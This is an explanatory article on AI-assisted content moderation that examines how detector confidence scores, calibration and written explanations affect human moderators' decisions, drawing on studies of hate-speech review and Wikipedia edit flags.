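# Confidence scores and written explanations in AI-assisted content moderation: do they help moderators?

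## How a flagged post reaches a human moderator, and what the screen shows

Content moderation means checking what people publish on an online service against the service's rules, and removing or restricting what breaks them. On large platforms, a machine-learning model called the detector usually checks a post before any person does. The detector may be a classifier trained on labelled examples or a general language model given a written prompt. If the detector does not settle the case alone, a person called a moderator decides whether the post breaks the rules. Some moderators are professionals employed by a platform or its contractor, and others are volunteers, as on Reddit and Wikipedia. Many experiments instead hire crowdworkers, who do short paid tasks online.

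Moderation software can show a confidence score or an explanation alongside the flagged post. The score is a number meant to indicate how likely the detector's verdict is to be right, and the explanation gives some account of why the detector flagged the post. Few experiments have tested directly whether these additions make decisions better or faster.

### From detector to decision

Someone on a neighbourhood forum might post, "A family from over the border has moved into number 12. Count your bicycles tonight." The post contains no slur or swear word, but most readers will take it to mean that immigrants steal.

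Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), several of whom worked at Snap, the company behind Snapchat, describe the usual route of a flagged post in *Explainability and Hate Speech*. Automatic systems look for violations, and the platform immediately removes whatever they flag with high confidence. Trained reviewers get the remaining flags, posts that users report, and appeals against moderation decisions.

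The documentation for Coop, an open-source review console from the nonprofit ROOST, describes the same route in more detail. According to ROOST's *Automated Routing & Enforcement*, a "signal" scores part of a post, such as its text, and a rule compares the score with a threshold. If the rule matches, Coop carries out the action the platform has attached to it, such as deleting the post or sending it to manual review. Further rules choose the review queue, and a post that matches none of them goes to a default queue. Suppose a platform automatically deletes posts that score 0.95 or higher and sends those that score from 0.5 up to 0.95 to review. If the detector gives the bicycle post 0.64, the post waits for a moderator. If the moderator removes it and the author appeals, a new job appears in the console. According to ROOST's *Appeals*, the job contains the post, the policies cited against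 it and the author's reason for appealing, and the reviewer upholds or overturns the decision.

Some platforms put a second model between the detector and the queue. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, a survey by Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026), explains that large language models are often too slow and expensive to read every post. Platforms therefore tend to reserve them for sarcasm, cultural nuance and complicated harassment, which smaller models handle badly.

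Two kinds of error can occur anywhere along this route: missed toxicity, where a post that breaks the rules stays up, and wrongly blocked speech, where the platform removes a harmless post. In a crude example of the second from *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026), a study of Reddit's moderation logs, a keyword filter removed a comment containing "entrenched" because the letters "tren" matched an entry in a ban on transgender topics. A platform that lowers its threshold misses less toxicity but blocks more harmless speech.

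### Five things a review screen can add

For the bicycle post, a review screen could show any of the following.

| Display | What the moderator would see |
|---|---|
| Confidence score | Toxic: 0.64 |
| Rule label | Hate speech, rule H4 |
| Text of the rule (generic explanation) | "Do not accuse people of crime on the basis of their national origin." |
| Highlighted phrases (structured explanation) | "family from over the border", marked as target; "Count your bicycles", marked as accusation of crime |
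| Written reason (free-text explanation, or rationale) | "The post implies that immigrants are thieves: the only ground for the warning is where the family comes from." |

The score doesn't show what is wrong with the post. A rule label narrows that down, and the rule's text explains the label, but both are identical for every post flagged under the same rule. A classifier that chooses among fixed categories can supply both, and Calabrese and colleagues say this approach takes the least computation.

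Highlighting requires a model that finds the relevant words and assigns each phrase a role. This works well for "immigrants are parasites", an example from the same paper, where one phrase names the target and the other makes the dehumanising comparison. It works less well for the bicycle post, where the word "bicycles" is harmless and the accusation has to be inferred. Researchers have therefore often used free text to explain implied hate, because it can state the inference. But a free-text explanation has no fixed parts, so it may not name the target, the author's intent or the offending words, which Mishra and colleagues (2019) considered the minimum for an explanation.

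### Tools in use in 2025 and 2026

Wikipedia's edit-review filters show volunteers a model's scores as labels, such as "May have problems" and "Very likely have problems". The model, ORES, learned from edits that human editors had scored. A volunteer can list the broad group and highlight the edits most likely to be problems in yellow or red. The filters target damage to articles, of which toxicity is only a part. MediaWiki's help page *New filters for edit review/Quality and Intent Filters*, as it stood in May 2024, reports that on English Wikipedia more than 90% of the edits flagged by the strictest filter are problems, but that it finds about 10% of all problem edits. The broadest filter finds about 82% of them, but about 15% of the edits it flags are problems.

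About one edit in twenty has a problem, so a batch of 1,000 contains roughly 50. The strict filter would find 5 of them and miss 45, with almost no false alarms. The broad filter would find 41, but a volunteer would have to check about 270 flagged edits, of which about 230 are fine. The labels are still in use. Editors already have highlighting on their watchlists, and a Wikimedia feature request to add it to revision history pages, *Highlight edits' contribution quality predictions on Revision history pages*, was still open in March 2026.

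Coop, the newer tool, reached its first major version in 2026 after a preliminary release in February, according to ROOST's *Coop 1.0*. Off Protocol's podcast episode *Policy Without Tools Is Just Poetry* names the social network Bluesky among its users. ROOST's *Administration* explains that moderators see the platform's policies on the page where they make decisions. An administrator can also require them to select a policy reason before they act. Commercial consoles differ in what they emphasise. Implio's review page lists the automation rules that an item matched and shows 20 items at a time by default, according to *Tour of Manual Moderation View*. *Safety Moderator*, from the game engine maker Unity, describes a dashboard that highlights whole messages.

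Written reasons come from language models. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two models that anyone can download and that apply whatever policy the user supplies. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, written with ROOST, includes a sample answer that combines most of the displays in the table. It has a verdict, the identifiers of the rules involved, a confidence of "high", and a one-sentence rationale: "Content compares a protected class to animals, which is dehumanizing." The guide does not state how often answers with "high" confidence are correct. It claims that the model's explanations and rule citations can reduce the mental load on moderators, but it reports no test of this with them.

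OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes an internal test in which the model received several policies at once and scored a point only if it matched the reference answer on every one. gpt-oss-safeguard-120b did this for 46.3% of texts, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 with reasoning switched on. OpenAI cautions that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better, and that the models are slow enough that it uses smaller classifiers to choose which content its internal equivalent checks. It also warns that the model's chain of thought can contain invented material, including language that does not reflect the policy it was asked to apply, so a screen that displays this reasoning could mislead moderators.

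Perspective API, for years a standard source of toxicity scores, will shut down after 31 December 2026, according to the *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* from Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs it. Jigsaw accepted new usage requests only until February 2026, so only existing users can still get scores for the few months that remain. Jigsaw cites advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) examines what the closure means for researchers who relied on the service for measurement. On the support forum of Discourse, a maker of discussion software, users who asked for a replacement were advised to use general language models.

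### Subtle toxicity and quick judgement

The bicycle post is an example of subtle toxicity, which means that it implies a demeaning claim without slurs or open insult. In this research, toxic posts that look harmless are called "hard-toxic", and harmless posts that look toxic are called "hard-non-toxic". One hard-non-toxic example from Reddit's logs is a comment that began "I'm scrolling comments like an idiot", which a filter removed because of the word "idiot".

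Moderators have little time for either. The 25 Snapchat professionals whom Calabrese and colleagues tested spent an average of about 18 seconds on a post. Readers notice a swear word almost at once, but to see what is wrong with the bicycle post, they have to work out who lives "over the border", connect bicycles with theft, and notice that the warning has no basis apart from the family's origin. Moderators with a long queue may be tempted to skip those steps and judge by vocabulary. This is an inference from the task, and it would take an experiment to show how often professionals do it. The same concern motivated the BiasX experiment, which gave crowdworkers written explanations of what posts imply.

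The habit is better documented in models. In their survey, Kath and colleagues cite work by Jaremko (2025) in which language models often relied on surface cues, flagging benign sentences that mentioned sensitive groups and missing harm expressed through euphemism. Implied toxicity is not easy for people to label either, even without a queue. Kath and colleagues also cite a dataset by Hartvigsen (2022) of mostly implicitly toxic statements, on which human annotators reached only moderate agreement about harm and intent.

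So a moderator would most like help with the posts on which the detector is least dependable. That makes overreliance, which means accepting the system's verdict or reason when it is wrong, a serious risk. For example, someone might write "Lock your bikes, three went missing last week", and the screen might show the explanation "This post implies that newcomers are thieves." A moderator who would have approved the post after a glance now has a well-phrased reason to remove it. Calabrese and colleagues report that Wang and colleagues (2023) saw wrong explanations apparently change annotators' minds in this way. But the annotators were crowdworkers, and Abercrombie and colleagues (2023) found that non-professionals quite often revise their view of a post over time without new information, so some of the changes may have had nothing to do with the explanation.

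### What counts as a correct decision

To test whether a display makes moderators more accurate, researchers need a correct decision for each post. In these experiments, a moderator's decision is correct if it matches the answer fixed in advance by a written policy. Calabrese and colleagues defend this choice on practical grounds. They argue that researchers can treat hate speech as a matter of opinion and record the full range of views, but a platform has to make a single decision on each post, and that decision has to follow its policy.

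Someone still has to apply the policy to each post to make the answer key, and that person can be wrong. The Snapchat study took its answers from PLEAD, a public dataset annotated by crowdworkers, which the researchers mapped onto Snapchat's internal rules. When the professional moderators saw 800 posts with no explanation, their individual agreement with the key ranged from 73.13% to 92.13%. The researchers note that it is odd to judge professionals by crowdworkers' labels when platforms treat professionals' decisions as the truth. Some of the apparent mistakes may be cases where the moderator's decision fit the policy better than the key's answer.

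Moderators also disagree with one another. Alipour and colleagues studied 4.27 million approvals and removals from 24 subreddits (Reddit communities) over the five years to November 2022. They counted a case as disputed if at least two moderators had taken opposing actions on the same comment. Disputed cases accounted for 13.54% of all actions.

That count of moderators includes bots, which account for much of the conflict. In 87% of the disputed sequences, a bot acted first and a person last, and in the great majority of those the person restored what the bot had just removed. Disagreement among people alone is harder to measure. According to the study, cases with only human moderators made up 53.86% of the disputed actions, which would be about 7% of the whole log, but only 7.79% of disputed sequences began and ended with a human. Every human-only case must begin and end that way, so both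 figures can be right only if those cases each contained far more actions than the rest.

The one-in-seven figure also doesn't measure how often two moderators would disagree if both looked at every post. Counting comments that only one person checked as undisputed lowers the figure, while including the many bot removals that people reversed raises it. The communities had all chosen to publish their logs, and most deal with politics or other contentious subjects, so the figure may not hold for the rest of Reddit, let alone for paid staff working from a detailed rulebook.

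The cases people dispute overlap with those they find hard to interpret. Trolling made up almost 10% of the disputed cases with a usable reason in the log, and about 5% of the undisputed ones. When one human moderator reversed another's decision, the second moderator had on average 51 days more experience. Alipour and colleagues also gave six language models the community's rules, asked them to approve or remove each comment, and scored the answers by macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that weighs both verdicts equally and reaches 1 when every answer is right. The best model, Llama 70B, scored 0.61 on undisputed cases with only human moderators and about 0.51 on disputed ones, the latter close to what guessing would achieve. The six models included GPT-5 Mini, from 2025, but not the strongest models of 2026.

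## What a confidence score measures

The 0.64 beside the bicycle post could come from any of several calculations and could estimate any of several things. The calculation and the thing it estimates both affect what a moderator can conclude from the score.

### How a classifier produces the number

A trained classifier reads a post and computes a raw value, called a logit, for each possible verdict. Logits can be any size, so a final step, the softmax function, converts them into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. With two verdicts, where z stands for a logit, the calculation is:

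P(toxic) = 1 / (1 + e^−(z_toxic − z_harmless))

If the two logits are equal, the result is 0.5. If the toxic logit is higher by 0.58, the result is 0.64, and if it is higher by 3, the result is 0.95.

A toxicity score is slightly different from the classifier's confidence in its verdict. With a threshold of 0.5, a post that scores 0.10 gets the verdict "harmless", and the classifier's confidence in that verdict is 0.90. A moderator's screen can show either number, and a moderator who sees "harmless, 0.10" might think the classifier is unsure.

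### Three ways to get a score from a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for every token that could come next. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026), a benchmark of automated moderators, turns each item into a question with two answers: (A) flag it, (B) don't. It then rescales the model's probabilities for the two letters so that they add up to 1. If A has a probability of 0.48 and B has 0.27, the score for flagging is 0.48 / 0.75, or 0.64.

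A second method is to ask the model to state its confidence, as Hu did with a scale from 1 to 10. This works even when the provider hides the token probabilities, as OpenAI does for gpt-5.4-mini. A third method is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the answers, and count how many agree. This costs more, and the score is coarse because with five answers and two possible verdicts, the majority can only be three, four or five.

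For all six general-purpose models in the benchmark, the stated figures matched the models' actual accuracy better than the token probabilities did. But token probabilities were better at ranking verdicts, since wrong verdicts more reliably got lower scores than right ones. Agreement across five answers was generally the weakest at ranking.

Confidence scores are also harder to interpret when a model writes out its reasoning before answering. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a study at Meta, found that the token probabilities of such models cluster near 0 and 1. The reasoning usually contains the conclusion before the model gives its answer, so the probability mostly reflects whether the answer follows from the reasoning, which may itself be wrong.

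As a remedy, the Meta researchers sampled several lines of reasoning and averaged the scores. If four attempts give 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.02, the average is 0.74, which at least reflects the disagreement. On one of Meta's tasks, four samples raised recall (the share of violations the detector finds) by about 0.05 with precision (the share of its flags that are right) held at 90%, and 32 samples did no better. On another task, the researchers had the model give a first verdict, answer narrower questions about the content, and then decide again, and recall at the same precision rose from 0.05 to 0.59.

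### One format, three quantities

A number between 0 and 1 can stand for any of these:

| Quantity | What 0.64 would mean for the bicycle post |
|---|---|
| Probability that the verdict is right | Of 100 posts flagged with this score, about 64 break the rule |
| Share of readers who would find the post toxic | About 64 of 100 readers would call this post toxic |
| Severity of the harm | The harm is nearly two thirds of the way up a scale from none to the worst |

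The share of readers who object to a post, the seriousness of the harm and the certainty of the estimate can differ widely for the same post. Almost everyone may agree that "You're an idiot" is rude, but the harm is slight. "See you outside school tomorrow" is probably innocent, but it would be serious if it were a threat. If readers are evenly split over a post, a score of 0.5 can be an exact estimate of the share who object.

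Readers often disagree about whether a comment is toxic. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, a 2021 study of how people rate comments, raters disagreed in some way about 85% of the comments. According to *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023), Perspective API's training labels recorded such disagreement, so a comment that six of ten raters called toxic was labeled 0.6. *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025) interprets the API's output the same way, taking a score of 0.7 to mean that seven in ten people would find the comment toxic.

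Hartmann and colleagues argue that Jigsaw's toxicity score does not correspond to annotator agreement, to severity or to how common toxicity is, partly because Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset that was half toxic. The meaning of a given score also changed over time, because Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2023 test in which about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic when run through a later version, and 232 changed the other way. But a moderation plugin for Discourse labels the same score a "confidence level" in its settings.

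Other services grade severity. Microsoft's *Content filter severity levels* lists four grades: safe, low, medium and high. Software that puts several services behind one interface can hide the difference. Mozilla.ai documents a library whose results all contain a field called "score". For results from Microsoft's service, the field holds severity, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, according to the library's page *Azure Content Safety*. For results from OpenAI's, it holds the highest probability for any category of harm, according to the page *OpenAI Moderation*. A platform that switched between these services but kept its threshold would be sorting posts by a different quantity.

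Descriptions of OpenAI's moderation scores have conflicted. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide suggests using the category scores for routing and review queues, and Mozilla.ai's page calls them calibrated. But a post in the forum thread *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API* quotes documentation warning that they "should not be interpreted as probabilities". At Sightengine, a moderation vendor, image scores reflect the model's confidence, while text scores reflect how likely someone is to find the text problematic.

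### Calibration

If a score is supposed to be the probability that a verdict is right, it can be checked against outcomes. A detector is calibrated if about 80% of the verdicts it scores 0.8 are right, about 60% of those it scores 0.6, and so on.

The usual summary of how far a detector falls short is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, researchers sort the verdicts into bins by confidence, compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin, and weight each gap by the bin's share of all verdicts:

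ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b, and N is the total. Suppose a detector has judged 100 posts:

| Average confidence | Verdicts | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 20 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.70 | 20 | 13 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.85 | 20 | 14 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| 0.95 | 40 | 32 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
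| **All** | **100** | **69** | **0.69** | | **ECE = 0.11** |

This detector is overconfident in every bin, and most overconfident where its scores are highest. A moderator who read 0.95 as "almost certain" would accept verdicts that are wrong one time in five.

A low ECE doesn't make a score useful. If the same detector attached 0.69 to every verdict, its ECE would be zero, but moderators couldn't use the score to tell which 31 verdicts were wrong. A useful score also has to rank wrong verdicts below right ones.

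Temperature scaling, a common fix for overconfidence, improves only calibration. Engineers divide the difference between the logits by a constant, the temperature, which they choose by testing on labelled examples. A temperature above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5. One model in Hu's benchmark needed a temperature of 6.2, which turns a score of 0.99 into 0.68. Scores stay on the same side of 0.5 and in the same order, so the verdicts and the ranking don't change. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) reports that the same method considerably improved the calibration of a classifier that judges whether claims are true.

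### How well calibrated language-model moderators are

Safety-Flag contains about 1,400 English items from seven public datasets, roughly half of them harmful. The items include statements about social groups and dialogue, but also prompts to chatbots and descriptions of immoral acts, so only part of the benchmark resembles a social media queue. Hu tested six general-purpose models that anyone can download, four models built for moderation, and three others for reference, but did not include human moderators.

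The results for the six general-purpose models were:

| Model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed | ECE, token probability | ECE, stated confidence | Wrong, all items | Wrong, most confident half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 0.126 | 0.088 | 13.6% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 0.168 | 0.105 | 17.3% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 26.1% | 0.195 | 0.086 | 20.5% | 8.4% |
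| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 10.2% | 0.197 | 0.166 | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 0.127 | 0.040 | 32.2% | 24.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 0.368 | 0.189 | 46.4% | 33.2% |

All six detectors were overconfident. Temperature scaling cut their calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6. A detector can have a relatively low calibration error and still perform poorly. OLMo had one of the lowest calibration errors, but it missed more than half of the harmful items, and about a quarter of its most confident verdicts were wrong.

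On ToxiGen, the dataset of mostly implied attacks on social groups, OLMo missed 72% of the toxic statements, including one that disabled children should be kept out of public schools. Mistral missed none, but it flagged 61% of the harmless statements. The scores also depended on the layout of the prompt. When Hu swapped the letters assigned to "flag" and "do not flag", OLMo's false-alarm rate on the items about immoral acts rose from 3% to 73%.

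The models built for moderation raised fewer false alarms and had lower calibration error on average, but one of them, ShieldGemma, missed about half of the harmful items. Its policy covers only four types of harm.

The six general-purpose models date from 2023 to early 2025 and are small by current standards. One of the newer reference models, gpt-4.1-mini from 2025, had an ECE of 0.146, no better than the best of the six. Hu gives no ECE for gpt-5.4-mini because its token probabilities are hidden. The benchmark therefore can't show whether the strongest models of 2026 are better calibrated.

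### The same detector on two platforms

Precision depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common toxic posts are to begin with. In Hu's benchmark, gpt-4.1-mini flagged 5.7% of harmless items and missed 24.9% of harmful ones. Suppose two platforms run it on 10,000 posts each, with the same prompt and threshold, and its error rates stay the same:

| | 1% of posts toxic | 20% of posts toxic |
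|---|---|---|
| Toxic posts | 100 | 2,000 |
| Toxic posts flagged | 75 | 1,502 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 564 | 456 |
| Precision | 12% | 77% |

On the first platform, about seven flags in eight are false alarms. On the second, about three in four are right.

The probability that a score represents also changes with the share of toxic posts. Suppose engineers calibrated a detector on data that was half toxic, like the data behind Perspective's scores. A toxicity score of 0.8 then means odds of 4 to 1 that a post is toxic. On a platform where 20% of posts are toxic, the starting odds are 1 to 4, so the odds for a post with that score fall to 1 to 1, or 50%. Where 1% of posts are toxic, they fall to 4 to 99, or about 4%. These figures hold if the platform's toxic posts resemble those in the calibration data, and its harmless posts do too. Even then, a platform needs to calibrate scores on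 its own posts and check them again when the mix of posts changes.

The same goes for the threshold, which Liu and colleagues set on validation data, to meet a target for precision and recall or for cost. Hu compares the costs of different detectors with this formula:

R = (1 − π) × false-alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate

In the formula, π is the share of content that is harmful, and λ is how many false alarms one miss is worth. Hu finds that OLMo is the preferred model when at most 5% of content is harmful. But at 5%, with misses and false alarms counting equally, OLMo would misclassify about 12% of content, while a detector that flagged nothing would misclassify 5%. When little content is harmful, moderation is worth doing only if a miss counts for much more than a false alarm.

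### Deciding when to pass a case to a person

A platform can train a second model to predict when the first is wrong, instead of relying on one score. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, did this with nine language models from the GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Llama families. Each model answered with a single digit that stood for "no", "yes", "not enough evidence" or "the definition doesn't settle it". The last two answers could themselves be useful, because a platform can send a case that lacks evidence to a senior reviewer and a gap in the definition to whoever writes the policy.

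The second model, a simple linear one, combined these "inconclusive" answers with token probabilities and stated confidence to estimate how likely the verdict was to be right. Cases with an estimate below a threshold went to a person. The researchers left out signals from written reasoning because prompting for reasoning inflated confidence and harmed calibration in their tests.

The tests covered 1,680 English texts and 1,500 short videos in 12 languages. The results were clearly better for text. With gpt-4o-mini, a 2024 model, the best single signal scored a right verdict higher than a wrong one about 84% of the time, and the method raised this to 93%. This measure is called AUC, and guessing would give 50%. The number of cases sent to people fell from 331 to 148, out of about 900. On the videos, some models improved and others got worse.

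The paper also reports that, with gpt-4o-mini on text, the expected cost fell from $132 to $38. The $38 figure is too low because the cost formula counts each caught error as a saving twice. It leaves out the cost of the error that the reviewer prevented, then subtracts that cost as well. Working back from the published numbers and counting each error once gives roughly $120. Trusting every verdict would have cost $127, and the best single-signal rule would have cost more than $200.

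The second model made escalation much more efficient, but it saved little compared with having no review. The paper assumes that a review costs 64% as much as an undetected error, so sending cases to people lowers the total cost only if more than 64% of the escalated verdicts are wrong. With gpt-4o-mini, the share was just over 64%. For five of the other six models tested on text, the corrected cost is higher than the cost of trusting every verdict. The result would be different for a platform that considers an undetected error much worse than the cost of a review. Under the paper's formula, the cost should rise as reviews become more expensive, but the figures for gpt-4o-mini go from 78 to 38 to 178, so the paper's check of other cost ratios doesn't help here.

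### The scores that reach the queue

Routing of this kind changes how useful a score is to the moderator who sees it. Suppose a perfectly calibrated detector scores 1,000 posts: 800 get 0.02, 100 get 0.98, 50 get 0.4 and 50 get 0.6. If the platform followed the detector on every post, it would be right 94% of the time. Suppose it instead handles the 900 clear cases automatically and sends the other 100 to moderators. Following the detector on those 100 posts would be right only 60% of the time. The scores are still calibrated, but every post in the queue has a score of 0.4 or 0.6, so the scores do little to help moderators tell which posts break the rules.

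Safety-Flag's figures imply a milder version of this. Gemma-2-9B was wrong on 8.4% of its most confident half, so it must have been wrong on about 26% of the half that would go to people. The effect was stronger in the text experiment by Bachar and colleagues, where about two thirds of the gpt-4o-mini verdicts that went to a person were wrong. A review screen that showed those verdicts without the second model's estimate would steer moderators towards the wrong answer more often than the right one.

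User reports and appeals can still bring posts with very high or very low scores into the queue, and a calibrated score is more informative for these posts. But the queue also includes posts where the detector was confident but wrong, and a report or appeal may be the first sign of the error.

Some detectors also rank their own errors poorly, so routing by confidence sends people the wrong cases. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) tested a model called Jev on decisions from six online communities. Its AUC ranged from just above 0.61 to 0.728, depending on the set-up, which is better than guessing but far from dependable. For another model, Laya, confidence often did not separate right answers from wrong ones, and the paper concludes that low confidence alone is not a reliable way to decide which of Laya's cases to automate.

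## Whether moderators decide better when they see the score

A score may not help much on the hard posts that fill a review queue. In *Hate Explained*, Carvallo, Mendoza and colleagues (2025) tested directly whether people moderate better when they see a score. They recruited 100 native English speakers through the crowdwork site Clickworker and asked each to judge whether about 63 posts were hate speech. An appendix calls the participants professional moderators, but the paper describes recruiting crowdworkers.

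The posts came from the Implicit Hate Corpus, a public dataset that contains both implied and open hate. Five senior moderators had selected them, and the experiment used only posts on which at least four of the five agreed. The detector was a version of HateBERT, a classifier from 2021.

### Seven displays compared

Some participants saw only the post, and some also saw the detector's score, which was the probability that the post was hate speech. Others saw tags on the text. Group tags marked mentions of a social group. Intent tags labelled a phrase as derogation, a threat, incitement to a hate crime, a negative comparison or general hostility. For comparison, the researchers also showed random numbers between 0 and 1 and highlights on random words.

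| Display | Participants right | Detector right | Seconds per post | Rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 67% | 70% | 27.0 | |
| Real score | 71% | 70% | 31.8 | 3.08 |
| Random score | 67% | 70% | 33.7 | 3.12 |
| Group tags | 68% | 64% | 34.1 | 3.46 |
| Random group tags | 64% | 70% | 39.5 | 2.54 |
| Intent tags | 79% | 70% | 33.3 | 3.81 |
| Random intent tags | 66% | 70% | 38.3 | 2.69 |

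When participants saw the real score, they were right 4 percentage points more often than with no aid, and took almost 5 seconds longer per post. Over 1,000 posts, that would mean 40 more correct decisions and about 80 minutes of extra work.

The 4-point difference could be due to chance. Results differed across the seven displays overall (p < 0.001), but the main text doesn't include a separate test of the real score against the random score or against no aid. If the roughly 6,300 decisions were split equally among the displays, the margin of error on a difference between two displays would be about 4 points either way. The real margin is probably wider, because decisions by the same person tend to be similar.

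Even if the gain is real, it may have come from seeing the detector's verdict rather than its confidence. A probability of hate speech conveys both, and no group saw the verdict without a number. Accepting every verdict would have given the right answer 70% of the time, so participants with the score did about as well as the detector alone.

Participants who saw a random score were right as often as those with no aid. Had they followed the random numbers, they would have been right about half the time, so they probably gave the score little weight. Participants also rated the model as almost equally certain whether the scores were real or random. Carvallo and colleagues conclude that people could not reliably recognise a meaningful score, but the ratings are weak evidence for this, because a random 0.95 looks just as certain as a real one.

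The researchers calibrated the scores with a method called conformal prediction, but they give no figure for how closely the scores matched outcomes. No known study has repeated the experiment with a newer detector.

### Why intent tags did better than the score

The intent tags raised accuracy to 79%, 12 points above no aid and 13 above random intent tags. The paper's headline gain of 12.9% over the detector is a relative increase, from 70% to 79%, or 9 points. The 41% increase in perceived helpfulness is also relative, and compares the average rating for intent tags with the rating for random ones. Participants took only 1.5 seconds longer per post with intent tags than with the score.

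Group tags barely helped, so highlighting alone doesn't explain the gain. In the bicycle post, a group tag would mark "A family from over the border", which could also appear in a post inviting neighbours to welcome the family. An intent tag would draw attention to "Count your bicycles tonight", the part that makes the post an accusation.

But an intent tag also reveals a verdict, since a harmless post should have no hateful intent to mark. Some of the gain may therefore have come from people following the tags rather than understanding the posts better. The paper does not report how accurate people would have been if they had called every tagged post hateful and every untagged post harmless.

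The test's design may also have favoured the tags. A November 2024 version of GPT-4o tagged the training posts under the same guidelines that the participants later received, and a smaller model was trained on these examples. The senior moderators chose the test posts from a dataset that was already tagged, so posts with sensible tags may have been more likely to be chosen. Four of the five senior moderators had to agree, so the test left out many of the disputed cases that a real queue contains.

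The detector's accuracy was 64% with group tags and 70% with each of the other displays. Either the posts or the detector must have differed, which makes small differences between displays even harder to interpret.

### Flags in Wikipedia's edit review

*Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2021) studied edit-review filters that Wikipedia volunteers used in their ordinary reviewing, across 23 language editions between January 2019 and March 2020. The volunteers saw coloured flags based on ORES scores, not the scores themselves. The flags mark edits as "maybe damaging", "likely damaging" or "very likely damaging", and only the last two appear by default.

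The study uses a regression discontinuity design based on the thresholds between flags. If a threshold were 0.60, an edit that scored 0.61 would get a flag and one that scored 0.59 would not, although the two are about equally likely to be damaging. The researchers compared edits within 0.03 of each threshold and adjusted for the gradual rise in damage as scores increase, so a sudden jump at the threshold can be attributed to the flag.

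The outcome was whether another person reverted (undid) the edit within 48 hours. These are the estimates for English Wikipedia, with 95% intervals:

| Flag | Reverted, just below the threshold | Reverted, just above it |
|---|---|---|
| Maybe damaging | 5.5–5.8% | 16.8–17.7% |
| Likely damaging | 24.3–25.8% | 46.1–48.7% |
| Very likely damaging | 72.1–73.5% | 79.5–81.0% |

At the lowest threshold, the flag tripled the chance of a revert. The result for the highest threshold is less reliable because bots on some editions automatically revert edits that cross it.

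The crowdworkers in the hate-speech experiment seem to have made little use of the numerical score, while Wikipedia's volunteers reacted strongly to coloured flags. One likely reason is that the flags affect which edits people look at. Volunteers choose from a long list of recent changes and may never look closely at many unflagged edits, whereas a moderator working through a queue has to judge every post in it. The Wikipedia result is therefore strong evidence that flags direct attention, but it doesn't show whether they also change how people judge an edit once they have opened it.

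#### Who gets reverted

The researchers also asked whether flags make reviewers rely less on who made an edit. Wikipedia lets unregistered people edit, but reviewers treat them with suspicion. Just below the "likely damaging" threshold, reviewers reverted 33.5% of edits by unregistered editors and 15.5% of edits by registered editors. Just above it, the figures were 50.2% and 44.5%. The flag shrank the gap from 18 percentage points to about 6, mainly because reviewers reverted more edits by registered editors they would otherwise have trusted. The gap also narrowed at the "maybe damaging" threshold. Both reductions occurred even though ORES itself is biased against unregistered editors.

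The result was the opposite for another sign of newness, the lack of a user page, which most committed editors create soon after registering. At the "maybe damaging" threshold, the flag raised the revert rate from 5.6% to 18.1% for registered editors without a page, and from 4.0% to 7.4% for those with one. TeBlunthuis and colleagues suggest that flags may replace some social cues and reinforce others. They caution that the groups may differ in other ways, because editors weren't randomly assigned to have an account or a page.

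#### Whether the extra reverts were right

The study counts a revert as controversial if a third person later undoes it, because it has no record of which decisions were correct. For unregistered editors, the "likely damaging" flag lowered the controversial share of reverts from 3.08% to 2.81%, and the "very likely damaging" flag lowered it from 3.33% to 2.92%. The researchers found no clear change at the lowest threshold or for registered editors without user pages.

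The researchers take the decrease as evidence that flags reduce the false positive rate, the share of harmless edits that reviewers revert. But they measured the share of reverts that someone disputes, which can fall even when reviewers revert more harmless edits. Out of 1,000 edits by unregistered editors just below the "likely damaging" threshold, the estimates imply 335 reverts, about 10 of them disputed. Just above it, they imply 502 reverts, about 14 of them disputed. The number of disputed reverts therefore rose, although they made up a slightly smaller share of all reverts.

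Many wrong reverts may also go unnoticed. The additional reverts didn't attract a higher rate of objections, which is reassuring, but the figures don't measure how many were correct.

### Experiments on other tasks

Experiments outside moderation separate the effect of the score from that of the verdict better than the hate-speech experiment does. Two compared people who saw only a model's verdict with people who also saw its score. Another showed everyone both and varied how well the scores were calibrated. The tasks in these experiments have clear answers but otherwise differ considerably from moderation.

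#### Better-placed trust, same accuracy

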